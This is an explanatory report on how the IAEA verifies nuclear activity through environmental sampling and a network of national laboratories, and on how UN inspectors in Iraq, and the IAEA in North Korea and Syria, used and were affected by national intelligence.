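Environmental sampling lets IAEA inspectors take evidence out of the inspected state on a few pieces of cotton cloth, and the state no longer controls them. But most of the laboratories that analyse these samples belong to other member states.

The IAEA prepares its sampling kits in a clean room at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. A kit contains cloths, gloves, bags, labels and foil for a clean working surface. Sampling takes at least two people. One touches the cloth and wipes the surface, and the other handles everything else. Before entering the site, the team swipe their hands and clothes so that the IAEA can later check whether they brought in any particles.

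At Seibersdorf, staff replace the name of the sampled site with a code. They measure the sample's gamma radiation for an hour, then scan the cloth inside its plastic bag with X-rays for four to five hours to see how much uranium is on it. These first measurements show what kind of detailed analysis the sample needs and whether it is safe to ship. The IAEA then sends subsamples to outside laboratories and analyses a selection itself.

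A laboratory can analyse a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, it burns the whole cloth at 600°C, dissolves the ash and measures the average composition. In particle analysis, it measures individual specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A speck of natural uranium oxide that size contains about 10 billion uranium atoms, 0.7% of which are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. In a speck of highly enriched uranium, the proportion can be 93%.

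If a cloth held one such speck among 10,000 natural ones, the average proportion of uranium-235 would rise only from 0.722% to 0.731%. This is a relative change of about 1.3%, and the IAEA handbook gives an accuracy of 1–5% for bulk measurements of this kind. Bulk analysis could therefore easily miss a speck that particle analysis could find.

One way to find uranium is to spread the particles on a plastic film and put the film in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks that etching makes visible under a microscope. The analyst picks out the most interesting particles by hand and measures them one at a time. With another method, secondary ion mass spectrometry, the analyst fires oxygen ions at the particles and can survey several thousand in one session.

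### Who analyses the samples

The IAEA's Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf has one section for nuclear material and another for environmental samples. The IAEA and Japan jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho for nuclear material taken at that site. The Seibersdorf laboratories and outside laboratories together form the Network of Analytical Laboratories. According to the IAEA, in August 2025 the network's 26 qualified laboratories belonged to the European Commission and 13 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

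The IAEA depends on these outside laboratories mainly for environmental samples. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024) explain in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* that Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but has room for at most 20% of the environmental ones. The IAEA was collecting about 600 environmental samples a year, twice as many as a decade earlier, so outside laboratories had to take at least 480. The IAEA therefore needs other governments' laboratories to look for undeclared nuclear activity, though it can check a state's declared material largely by itself.

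One of the two British laboratories, at Preston, belongs to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL). The other, at Aldermaston, belongs to AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. In *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026), UKNNL describes its sample analysis as, in effect, an independent forensic service. UKNNL is independent of the inspected state, but it works for the British government and manages that government's support programme for the IAEA.

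Coding the samples helps to protect the result from such interests, because an analyst who doesn't know where a sample came from can't easily favour or harm the country concerned. But an experienced analyst might still recognise particles from a particular enrichment plant, or connect an urgent, unusual sample with an inspection in the news. Bias and leaks are then both possible, so the IAEA also needs a second result.

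### When laboratories agree by mistake

The IAEA can divide a sample between laboratories in different countries and compare their findings, so no single government controls all the results. The comparison is less useful if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two laboratories wrongly reports a particle of highly enriched uranium in 2% of samples that contain none. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same sample 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). With 600 such samples a year, that would be about one joint false alarm every four years.

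Now suppose that all the errors have the same cause, such as a contaminated batch of cloths. Whenever one laboratory is wrong, the other is too, so the joint rate goes back up to 2%, or 12 false alarms a year. Even a partly shared flaw does a lot of damage:

| Share of each laboratory's errors with a common cause | Both wrong about the same sample |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.04% |
| One-tenth | 0.23% |
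| Half | 1.0% |
| All | 2.0% |

A third laboratory would further reduce the independent errors but not those the laboratories share. The percentages are invented, and real error rates vary with the method and the sample.

Laboratories in different countries can share a source of error. In the 2011 handbook's bulk method, analysts add a measured amount of a rare isotope, known as a spike, and work out the quantity of uranium or plutonium by comparison with it. The spikes come from a European Commission institute in Geel, Belgium. If the label on a batch overstated the amount of spike by 3%, every laboratory using that batch would overstate the uranium by 3%, and their results would agree. The measured proportions of the sample's own isotopes, which show whether the uranium is enriched, would still be right.

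The IAEA can expose some of these problems with control samples, whose contents it knows. For example, a laboratory should find no uranium on a blank cloth and should report the correct composition of known particles on another. If a control arrives under an ordinary code, the analysts don't know that it is a test. A blank also checks the cloths themselves, provided it comes from the same batch as the inspectors' cloths.

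The IAEA's comparison exercises can identify a single careless laboratory, but they can reveal an error common to all the laboratories only if someone has established the correct answer independently. The IAEA needs certified reference materials for this, and support programmes also provide some of these. STR-410 lists better quality control for particle analysis, with suitable reference materials, among its top priorities.

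Disagreement between laboratories is also difficult to interpret. Two pieces of the same cloth may hold different specks, so one laboratory can find enriched uranium and the other miss it without either making a mistake. If the IAEA always required laboratories to agree, it would overlook real evidence. If two laboratories each independently miss a real trace 10% of the time, at least one of them will miss it 19% of the time. A better response is to analyse more of the archived material or go back for another sample.

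### Rare skills and the cost of withdrawal

The IAEA can compare results only if more than one laboratory can do the analysis. That is a problem for the rarest analyses, such as finding out when someone last purified the uranium in a single particle. The date can show whether contamination came with old equipment or from recent undeclared work.

Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium in a particle reveals its age. After ten years, a highly enriched uranium particle of the usual size contains only about 2,800 atoms of thorium-230 among 10 billion atoms of uranium. Secondary ion mass spectrometry detects roughly one uranium atom in a thousand. At the same rate for thorium, it would detect about three atoms, too few to date the particle reliably. Laboratories need larger or older particles, or better instruments. Seibersdorf and other members of the network were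 still developing the technique in 2025. The IAEA also wants outside help analysing particles that contain both uranium and plutonium.

If only one government's laboratory could date a disputed particle, the IAEA would have no second laboratory to check the result. It could still test the laboratory's skill by sending it particles of known age labelled only with a code, but this would not protect the IAEA against a false report on the one sample that the government cared about and recognised.

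According to Balsley and colleagues, a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify even for more common analyses, and the network was already short of capacity. In 2024 an environmental sample took on average a month longer to process than in 2019. Suppose that one country handled a quarter of the 480 samples sent to outside laboratories and then stopped. The IAEA would have to find room elsewhere for 120 samples a year. If the other laboratories were full, between 240 and 600 samples would pile up before a replacement qualified.

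Equipment already in place gives the IAEA more time to adjust when outside support ends. When the manufacturer stopped supporting VACOSS, an electronic seal from the late 1970s, the IAEA could bring in a more secure type gradually. If a government stopped supporting the current camera, the ones in use would still work, and their modular design would help technicians maintain them while spare parts lasted. A loss of laboratory support would disrupt environmental sampling sooner, because every sample needs laboratory time. Inspectors could go on collecting swipes, but as the queue grew they would wait longer to learn which places they needed to visit again.

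## United Nations inspectors in Iraq and national intelligence, 1991–2003

The IAEA can test a laboratory by sending it a sample of known composition, but it has no such test for a tip from an intelligence service. Two United Nations inspectorates in Iraq relied on such tips. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked there from 1991 to 1998, took help from almost any government that offered it. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had less than four months in Iraq before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and its chairman tried to keep the intelligence agencies at a distance.

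### Borrowed staff and a borrowed spy plane

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created UNSCOM to deal with the weapons and missiles, and asked the IAEA to dismantle the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. Economic sanctions would stay in force until Iraq had disarmed.

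The resolution did not set out the inspectors' rights, so UN officials drafted them. Iraq accepted the draft on 14 May 1991, after heavy pressure from the Council. It allowed inspectors to enter any site without notice, keep documents, question people, take samples and fly over the country. The Additional Protocol later gave the IAEA much weaker rights in other countries.

UNSCOM had these powers before it had any inspectors. The IAEA could find nuclear specialists among its own staff, but UNSCOM had to ask governments for people. Tucker (1996) describes this arrangement in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, drawing on his own time as an UNSCOM inspector. Governments lent hundreds of experts, many from defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. Germany supplied transport planes, helicopters and pilots. Before the German planes arrived, inspectors flew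 in on a barely airworthy aircraft from Romania's state airline.

The UN told the inspectors not to take instructions from any government, much as Article VII.F tells IAEA staff. Tucker thought that national interests still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously, though most teams soon came to identify with the mission. National and UN roles also overlapped at a higher level. Hatt, who wrote *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), was one of UNSCOM's commissioners for about three years while he held a senior post in Britain's defence ministry. Britain also provided policy staff for UNSCOM's headquarters in New York.

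UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq's declarations were false. It sent copies of them to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with information about sites that Iraq had left out. A few also showed satellite photographs, but only to the chairman's office and the chief inspectors, because the resolution of the pictures was secret. UNSCOM's analysts could not keep the photographs to study again or compare with later ones.

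The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to get round this problem. From September 1991, UNSCOM chose places for the plane to photograph and kept the developed film. This gave it much more control over the evidence, but it had to tell the US government before each flight where it wanted pictures, so Washington always knew which places interested the inspectors. The CIA also analysed the film.

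### What the intelligence uncovered

In 1991 American analysts had overhead pictures of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq that they could not identify. That June a human source helped IAEA inspectors identify these as calutrons, electromagnets that can enrich uranium by a method most countries had long abandoned. David Kay, an American who led early nuclear inspections, arrived unannounced at a military base, and his team saw trucks leaving by the back gate. The inspectors chased the trucks and photographed calutrons on board while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, according to Frontline's American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999). The overhead pictures, the source and the inspectors' photographs were very strong corroboration because they had separate origins and supported the same conclusion.

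That September, Kay's team found plans for a nuclear weapon in a government building in Baghdad. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days, until the United States threatened to intervene. Kay told Frontline that he did not think he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other outside information.

Inspectors could not always act on intelligence in time. In July 1992 UNSCOM had information that Iraq was keeping an archive of weapons documents in its agriculture ministry. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in, the Security Council did nothing, and the team withdrew after a man tried to stab one of them through a car window. By the time inspectors got inside, weeks later, the documents were gone. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector, says in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that some of the documents turned up on a chicken farm in 1995,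 so the tip was probably right.

UNSCOM also built its own ability to analyse evidence. Its Information Assessment Unit, which began with analysts on loan from national intelligence services, combined inspection reports with U-2 film and information from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. By 1996, according to Tucker, the unit was choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections.

Technical knowledge helped UNSCOM follow up a tip about the Al Hakam factory. Iraqi officials claimed that it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, but one of its driers could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size to lodge deep in human lungs. UNSCOM also noticed that Iraq's list of ten biological weapons scientists included leaders and technicians but nobody in between. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on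 the programme. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the Iraqi general who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and described much that UNSCOM had missed. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in June 1996.

Hatt gives British figures for what UNSCOM destroyed or made harmless, including 48 Scud missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of their ingredients. He adds that this was more than the 1991 bombing campaign destroyed. The totals show how well inspection worked, but they do not measure the value of intelligence, because they also include weapons that Iraq declared.

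### Israel as a second supplier

Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to help set up the Information Assessment Unit. He came to think that the CIA's analysis of the U-2 film was inadequate, and the CIA would not let him spend weeks with its photo interpreters. With the approval of Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, he took film to Israel instead. The cooperation with Israel began in July 1995. Ritter says he asked the US government in writing each time he wanted to take film there, and that it agreed.

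Israeli analysts could identify who worked in a building shown on the film, or what had recently gone in and out. Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for the Washington Post, told Frontline that Israel gained access to American imagery in return. Israel was hardly neutral, since Iraq had fired Scud missiles at it in 1991, but UNSCOM could check many of its claims through inspections. In late 1995, Israel reported that Iraq had dumped missile parts in the Tigris. Divers recovered dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes, which guide missiles in flight, from the riverbed.

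Israel gave UNSCOM a second source of intelligence, but the inspectors still depended on the United States. Ritter claims that without Israel the flow of information would have stopped by the end of 1995. Because the film was American, UNSCOM needed US permission to show it to Israel, and some US officials resented losing control of what the inspectors learned. When Ritter planned to intercept another shipment of gyroscopes at the Jordanian border and track it into Iraq, the CIA confiscated it, reportedly because it feared that the parts would reach the Iraqi government.

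By 1998 Ritter had lost both of his intelligence sources and had no way to replace them. Israel no longer gave him information, the CIA had stopped letting him use its intercepts, and the FBI had opened an espionage inquiry into his dealings with Israel.

### Listening to Iraqi communications

Inspectors in the mid-1990s often reached a suspected site and found it empty. Ritter therefore designed inspections to reveal how Iraq moved items out of inspectors' reach. His team arrived without warning while a U-2 photographed the area, and inspectors used CIA-supplied equipment to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. CIA paramilitary specialists helped plan these inspections. According to Ritter, Ekeus knew who they worked for, but the two men did not discuss it.

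The Special Security Organization, which UNSCOM believed was hiding the weapons, also guarded President Saddam Hussein. The same people might therefore use the same radios to discuss moving a crate out of an inspector's reach and where Saddam would sleep. UNSCOM wanted only the first kind of information, but the United States, which wanted Saddam out of power, could use both. Listening equipment that helped the inspectors would have been just as useful to an American spy.

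Another operation, which UNSCOM had not approved, used its surveillance cameras. The cameras recorded on tapes that inspectors had to drive out to collect. The United States offered to build radio relay towers that would send the pictures straight to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. Gellman told Frontline that some of the installers were covert CIA operatives, who built in a hidden antenna that could pick up microwave communications. He said the CIA learned a lot about Iraq's armed forces this way, most of it unrelated to UNSCOM's work.

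UNSCOM let the donor design and install the towers. To find this antenna, it would have needed engineers from another country to take the towers apart and ask what each component was for. Digital signatures like those on the IAEA's cameras would not have exposed the antenna, because UNSCOM's pictures could have been genuine.

American newspapers disclosed these activities in early 1999. In January, anonymous US officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. The Washington Post then described the hidden antenna. Ekeus, who had left UNSCOM in 1997, told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown a "fatal lack of judgment". Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded him, said that if the operation had happened, it was wrong, because UNSCOM had to be able to tell the world that its business was disarmament.

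### What is known and what Ritter claimed

The participants broadly agree that the CIA gave UNSCOM equipment and people, and that its leaders wanted this help. Kay called the arrangement a "bargain with the devil" because intelligence agencies were bound to use the access for their own purposes. The account of the antenna is less certain because it depends on Gellman's reporting and on Ritter, but Ekeus spoke of it as a fact.

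Ritter's larger claim is that the United States eventually took over the whole interception programme, and that UNSCOM no longer knew what the Americans were collecting, how much or when. He also says he took an earlier suspicion to Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman. By his account, Duelfer said he could not talk about it and advised Ritter to stop digging or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter is the only source for this conversation, and Frontline's film includes no reply from Duelfer.

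Ritter's claims call for caution. When he resigned in August 1998, he complained that Washington and the Security Council were doing too little to enforce disarmament. He made the spying charges later, after US officials had leaked news of the FBI investigation, and said he was defending himself. He also changed his interpretation of an important find, papers that an inspector had seized from the Special Security Organization. In the 1999 film he described them as evidence of secret biological weapons work, but Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, explains that the unit tested food for Saddam and other senior officials. The later account weakens his earlier interpretation, but it does not show that he was wrong about what he saw inside UNSCOM.

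Kay doubted Ritter's account of events and thought the real problem was Iraq's behaviour. Richard Haass, who had advised President George H. W. Bush, said that the charges had done UNSCOM and the United States "a great disservice", which is not the same as saying they were false.

The most serious charge, made by Ritter, is that the United States used information from his inspections to choose targets for Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Bombs hit the rooms where a commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept at a barracks in Tikrit, and Ritter argued that only people who had been inside could have known about those rooms. Butler strongly doubted the charge. He thought the Pentagon had too many sources to rely on any one of them for targeting, and that Ritter could not know whether it had used his information.

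Ritter had left UNSCOM four months before the bombing, so he was inferring the source of the intelligence from what was bombed. He would be wrong if the United States had learned about the barracks from an informer there or by overhearing someone describe it. If it overheard them through the hidden antenna, UNSCOM's equipment would have contributed to the bombing even though its inspectors' reports had not. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

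The role of UNSCOM's written report is much clearer. Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain used his report to justify the attack, which began before the Council could discuss the report. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return. Ritter thought Butler had given in to American pressure, but even an entirely fair report would have served the same purpose, because an inspectorate cannot control what a powerful member does with its findings.

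Gellman, in Frontline's *Who Killed UNSCOM?*, blames UNSCOM's collapse on the rival agendas of the governments that supplied it, while Kay blames Iraq first and the divided Security Council second. The order of events supports Kay, because Iraq was hiding weapons and obstructing inspectors in 1991, years before anyone built the relay towers. But the spying made one of Iraq's complaints true when France, Russia and China were already losing patience with sanctions.

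Iraq may have had informers inside the inspectorates. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, claimed that two people at the IAEA had reported to Iraq. He also said that when UNSCOM questioned Hussein Kamel after Kamel's defection, Kamel recognised a man in the room as one of his own informers and threw him out. Defectors can exaggerate, but Hamza's account illustrates how leaks can also help the inspected state.

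### UNMOVIC's one-way rule

In December 1999 the Security Council created UNMOVIC through Resolution 1284. Four members abstained, including France, Russia and China. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue, whereas most of UNSCOM's inspectors had been on loan from governments. The resolution also set up a College of Commissioners, a group of diplomats and disarmament experts, to advise the chairman. The Washington Institute, an American research group, noted that the Council gave itself more control over UNMOVIC than it had over UNSCOM. This made UNMOVIC more dependent on agreement among the Council's members.

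Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became chairman of UNMOVIC. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, he said his impression was that intelligence had entered UNSCOM by many routes and that several groups had handled it. At UNMOVIC, a single officer would receive all intelligence and assess it critically, and only Blix would also have the right to see it. UNMOVIC would need the supplier's consent before using an item to plan an inspection or question someone, and it would give nothing in return. Blix promised to dismiss any inspector who was also working for another agency.

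These rules mainly protected against leaks. They did less to prevent selective or mistaken intelligence, because the supplier still chose what to send and could forbid UNMOVIC to show it to others. For example, if the officer needed a chemist to judge a report about nerve gas, the supplier could refuse, and he would have to judge it alone. Blix accepted this because he thought suppliers would otherwise send nothing. He also expected much of the intelligence to be false, since he estimated that there was almost as much disinformation in the world as good information.

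Although the rule forbade trading in secrets, intelligence agencies could still learn what interested the inspectors. Blix acknowledged that UNMOVIC might have to tell agencies what it was interested in, and its questions could reveal a lot. An agency that named a building and heard a week later that inspectors had visited it would also know that they had taken the tip seriously.

The UN paid UNMOVIC's inspectors from its own funds, but the best-qualified people still came from national weapons laboratories and armed forces, and many would return there. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that promotes critics of US policy, Blix said that 30 of the inspectors were American, more than from any other country.

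### The objection to a one-way rule

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, thought that a strict one-way rule would make inspections worse. It argued that governments need to hear what inspectors find so that their intelligence agencies can judge informers by their results, correct their analysis and give the inspectors better leads. Governments can also use the findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws, and they may share more when they see that inspectors use their secrets properly.

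Suppose an informer names ten buildings to an intelligence agency, and inspectors find nothing in the first nine. The agency will probably distrust the tenth claim if it learns of these results, but otherwise it may pass the claim on with the same confidence as before. The inspectors cannot easily discount the claim themselves, because the agency may not tell them that all ten came from the same person.

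ISIS proposed a controlled exchange of information relevant to the inspections, without turning inspectors into spies, and agreed with Blix that inspectors had to be impartial. But it is difficult to decide what counts as relevant. A report that a bunker holds no missiles is useful feedback to the agency that suggested inspecting it, but a description of the bunker's doors and guards could help someone bomb it. UNSCOM's history gave Iraq good reason to fear that information from inspections would be used for such attacks.

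### Inspections from November 2002

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and inspections resumed on 27 November. That month, the British Foreign Office advised Prime Minister Tony Blair to offer Blix intelligence support, in a briefing later published by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The Foreign Office did not want to compromise UNMOVIC's independence, but it thought the inspectorate needed more credibility with some people in the United States. These aims could conflict because those Americans already believed that Iraq had the weapons.

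In PBS's *Hans Blix Responding to Iraq*, Blix said that the best thing would be for a member state to tell him where it had evidence of weapons. In early 2004 the CIA acknowledged that before the war it had given the UN no information on 21 of the 105 suspect sites it had ranked as high or medium priority. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence found that officials had been wrong to say publicly that the CIA had shared information on all of these sites.

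American searches after the invasion found no banned weapons programmes, so inspecting the 21 sites could not have proved the case for war. But Congress and other governments did not know that then. Knowing that inspectors still lacked a fifth of the list would have given them a stronger reason to allow the inspections more time.

UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction. In a 2004 talk published by the IAEA, Blix said that inspectors had found something in only three cases at the sites intelligence agencies had suggested: some nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. He had told the Security Council that more inspections were needed to decide whether such items were remnants of old programmes or signs of a larger hidden stock. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he also told the Council that inspectors in a society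 as closed as Iraq's needed information from defectors and governments, and that they had to examine it critically.

Inspectors could often correct intelligence by visiting a building. In October 2002 President George W. Bush showed satellite pictures of Al Furat, a former centrifuge factory, and suggested that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme there. The inspectors had free access to the site and knew it had become a repair shop for air-defence missiles. Robert Kelley, who was the IAEA's deputy for analysis in Iraq, gives this example in *Twenty years ago in Iraq*, an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Inspectors also visited places that an Iraqi defector had linked to weapons work and found them harmless.

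### The aluminium tubes

Around 2001, a CIA analyst noticed that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. He suspected they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Other American experts disagreed, but the claim reached the press in September 2002. President Bush repeated it in January 2003, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the Security Council on 5 February.

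The IAEA already knew about such tubes because inspectors had found thousands of them in Iraq in the 1990s. The tubes matched those in the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq had been trying to copy since the 1980s. The Medusa is fired from aircraft, and Iraq wanted a version it could fire from the ground. Kelley and his colleagues studied small rockets, then went through Iraq's purchase records, factories, tests and stockpiles, and found that the rocket programme accounted for the tubes.

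The American mistake came partly from consulting too few people. To find out whether the tubes could be for rockets, the CIA asked only the army's centre for intelligence on ground weapons, which replied that ground-launched rockets did not need such precise tubes. The centre apparently did not know that Iraq was copying an aircraft rocket, which specialists at the US Air Force's research laboratory could have recognised. Kelley writes for SIPRI as a participant who wants to vindicate the inspectors, but the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, later confirmed that the tubes were probably for rockets.

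The dispute shows why an inspectorate should ask an intelligence supplier whether others in its government disagree. Nuclear experts at the US Department of Energy thought the CIA was wrong. If the IAEA had received only the CIA's conclusion, it could have mistaken one agency's opinion for the combined judgement of the United States. A friendly source leaked internal CIA correspondence to the IAEA showing that the CIA knew the tubes matched the Medusa's, but inspectors cannot count on such leaks.

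On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges, according to a United Nations press release. The Iraq Inquiry records that he also found that Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes had broken the sanctions rules.

### The Niger documents

The same day, ElBaradei revealed that papers about a uranium sale to Iraq were forged. American and British officials had said for months that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa, and President Bush repeated the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. The claim was based on these papers, which seemed to record an agreement by Niger to sell Iraq several hundred tonnes of uranium. The IAEA asked the United States for its evidence and received the papers in February.

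Accounts differ on how the documents reached the IAEA. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a secret memorandum of 11 March that the agency has since released, states that the United States gave the IAEA the documents it had requested and expressed concern about whether they were genuine. Kelley remembers a delay of several months, which ended only when someone in the State Department passed the documents on unofficially to undermine the CIA. The memorandum was written at the time, but the CIA had an interest in appearing cooperative. In both accounts, the IAEA did not have the documents when Bush made his speech.

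VOA reported that once the IAEA had the suspect papers, it obtained letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the papers. One suspect letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, referred to the constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999. According to Kelley, the leader of the IAEA's Iraq team needed only hours to show that the papers were crude forgeries. Warrick (2003) reported in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* that independent experts also examined them. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic".

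The IAEA could do this because it had the documents themselves and could check the names and dates in them against records that the supplier did not control. While it had only a summary of the claim, it could not have spotted a minister's name from the wrong decade. The forger's carelessness also helped, since the right minister's name would have made the inspectors' job much harder. They faced harder questions of authenticity in the later dispute over documents about Iran.

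Iraq might still have sought uranium even though the contract was forged, so the IAEA also questioned officials from Iraq and Niger, and Iraq gave inspectors access to its records. ElBaradei reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. Kelley adds that Iraq already had a stock of uranium that it could have diverted to a weapons programme.

In its memorandum of 11 March, the CIA did not dispute that the documents were fake. The invasion began nine days later. Washington received the most important corrections directly and in public, which weakens the argument that Blix's one-way rule kept governments from correcting their mistakes. It could also have asked the many inspectors who were American specialists. Kelley raised the problem with a contact at the US mission in Vienna, who told him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say".

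The CIA's failure to recognise that the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme began in the Clinton years, when the CIA concentrated on the little that remained unknown, according to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic study of American intelligence on Iraq. Feedback of the kind ISIS wanted could still have helped an agency that was willing to change its mind. But in early 2003, the US officials who needed persuading were not listening to the inspectors or to the government analysts who already had doubts about the tubes.

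## North Korea and Syria: satellite evidence shared early and late

The United States gave the IAEA the Niger documents only weeks before the invasion of Iraq, and the timing of American intelligence also mattered in North Korea and Syria. In 1992 the IAEA received American satellite pictures of suspected North Korean sites while its inspectors were already working in the country. The United States didn't share its evidence about a Syrian reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it.

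### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. Its first declaration, that May, listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated a small amount there once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, visited the plant in May 1992. When the IAEA asked about a pilot plant, North Korea replied that it had gone straight from separating a few grams in the 1970s to building the full-sized plant.

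Inspectors began work in June and took samples of the plutonium and nuclear waste. If both came from the same fuel, as North Korea's account implied, their compositions should have matched. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that they did not match, comparing them to two gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing instead of one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

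The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, nearly two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool. Waste on that scale needs a storage site, which a satellite can photograph.

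### The pictures from Yongbyon

The United States, which Blix described only as "a third party", told the IAEA about places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into one of them, a building near the reprocessing plant. The North Koreans said it had a single storey, and the officials saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. The IAEA later saw satellite pictures, taken during the building's construction, that showed a lower storey apparently designed for nuclear waste. Landscaping had since hidden it.

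Other pictures, from that autumn, showed North Korea covering a second site with earth. It had erased the road and planted trees and shrubs. The IAEA had some way to judge this evidence for itself, because the site's layout closely resembled a waste store its inspectors knew at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. The agency also dropped another location from its enquiries after the two officials visited it.

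The samples made the satellite images more credible. Someone in Washington could have doctored an image, but not the waste that inspectors had collected in North Korea. The images still could not show what was in the lower storey or underground.

Blix first asked for an informal visit to both places, which he hoped North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to request one when the information a state has provided is inadequate. The IAEA had never used this power at an undeclared site before.

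Later that month, IAEA experts explained the discrepancies to the Board in closed session and showed members the satellite pictures. In the Iraq case, governments had shown such photographs only to the office of UNSCOM's chairman and to chief inspectors. This time, 35 governments could see the evidence before deciding whether to support the demand, although they saw only what the United States had chosen to supply. On 25 February the Board called for access to the two sites without a vote.

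### North Korea's objection

North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also accused the IAEA of acting on an enemy's intelligence, since the pictures came from the United States and the Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. A large American and South Korean military exercise that spring gave it another reason to refuse inspectors.

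The objection had some merit, since North Korea had as much reason as Iraq to fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

But the objection did not explain the samples. The IAEA had grounds for a special inspection even without the American pictures, because North Korea's account of its plutonium was inadequate. The pictures affected which two places it asked to see. Blix told the Board that the Secretariat was looking for missing waste and could not ignore information about sites that appeared to hold it.

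On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal demand, the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. The IAEA reported that by March 1994 North Korea had accepted inspections in principle, but only at its seven declared sites. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) shows that researchers were still watching the two disputed places by satellite.

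### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

Syria began building at Dair Alzour, in its eastern desert, in 2001 and had almost finished by 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Israeli aircraft bombed the site on 6 September 2007. Within days Syria demolished what was left and bulldozed the ground, and later put up a new building there (Clawson and Schenker, *Syria's Reactor*, 2008).

In April 2008 the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor but had not started operating and contained no nuclear material. There were also allegations that North Korea had helped to build it and that three other places in Syria were connected with it. Syria said that the building had been a military facility for missiles.

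Inspectors visited Dair Alzour in June 2008. Their environmental samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. A reactor of the alleged type would contain graphite, but the particles were too small for analysts to tell whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor. The steel was suitable for a reactor but also for other uses.

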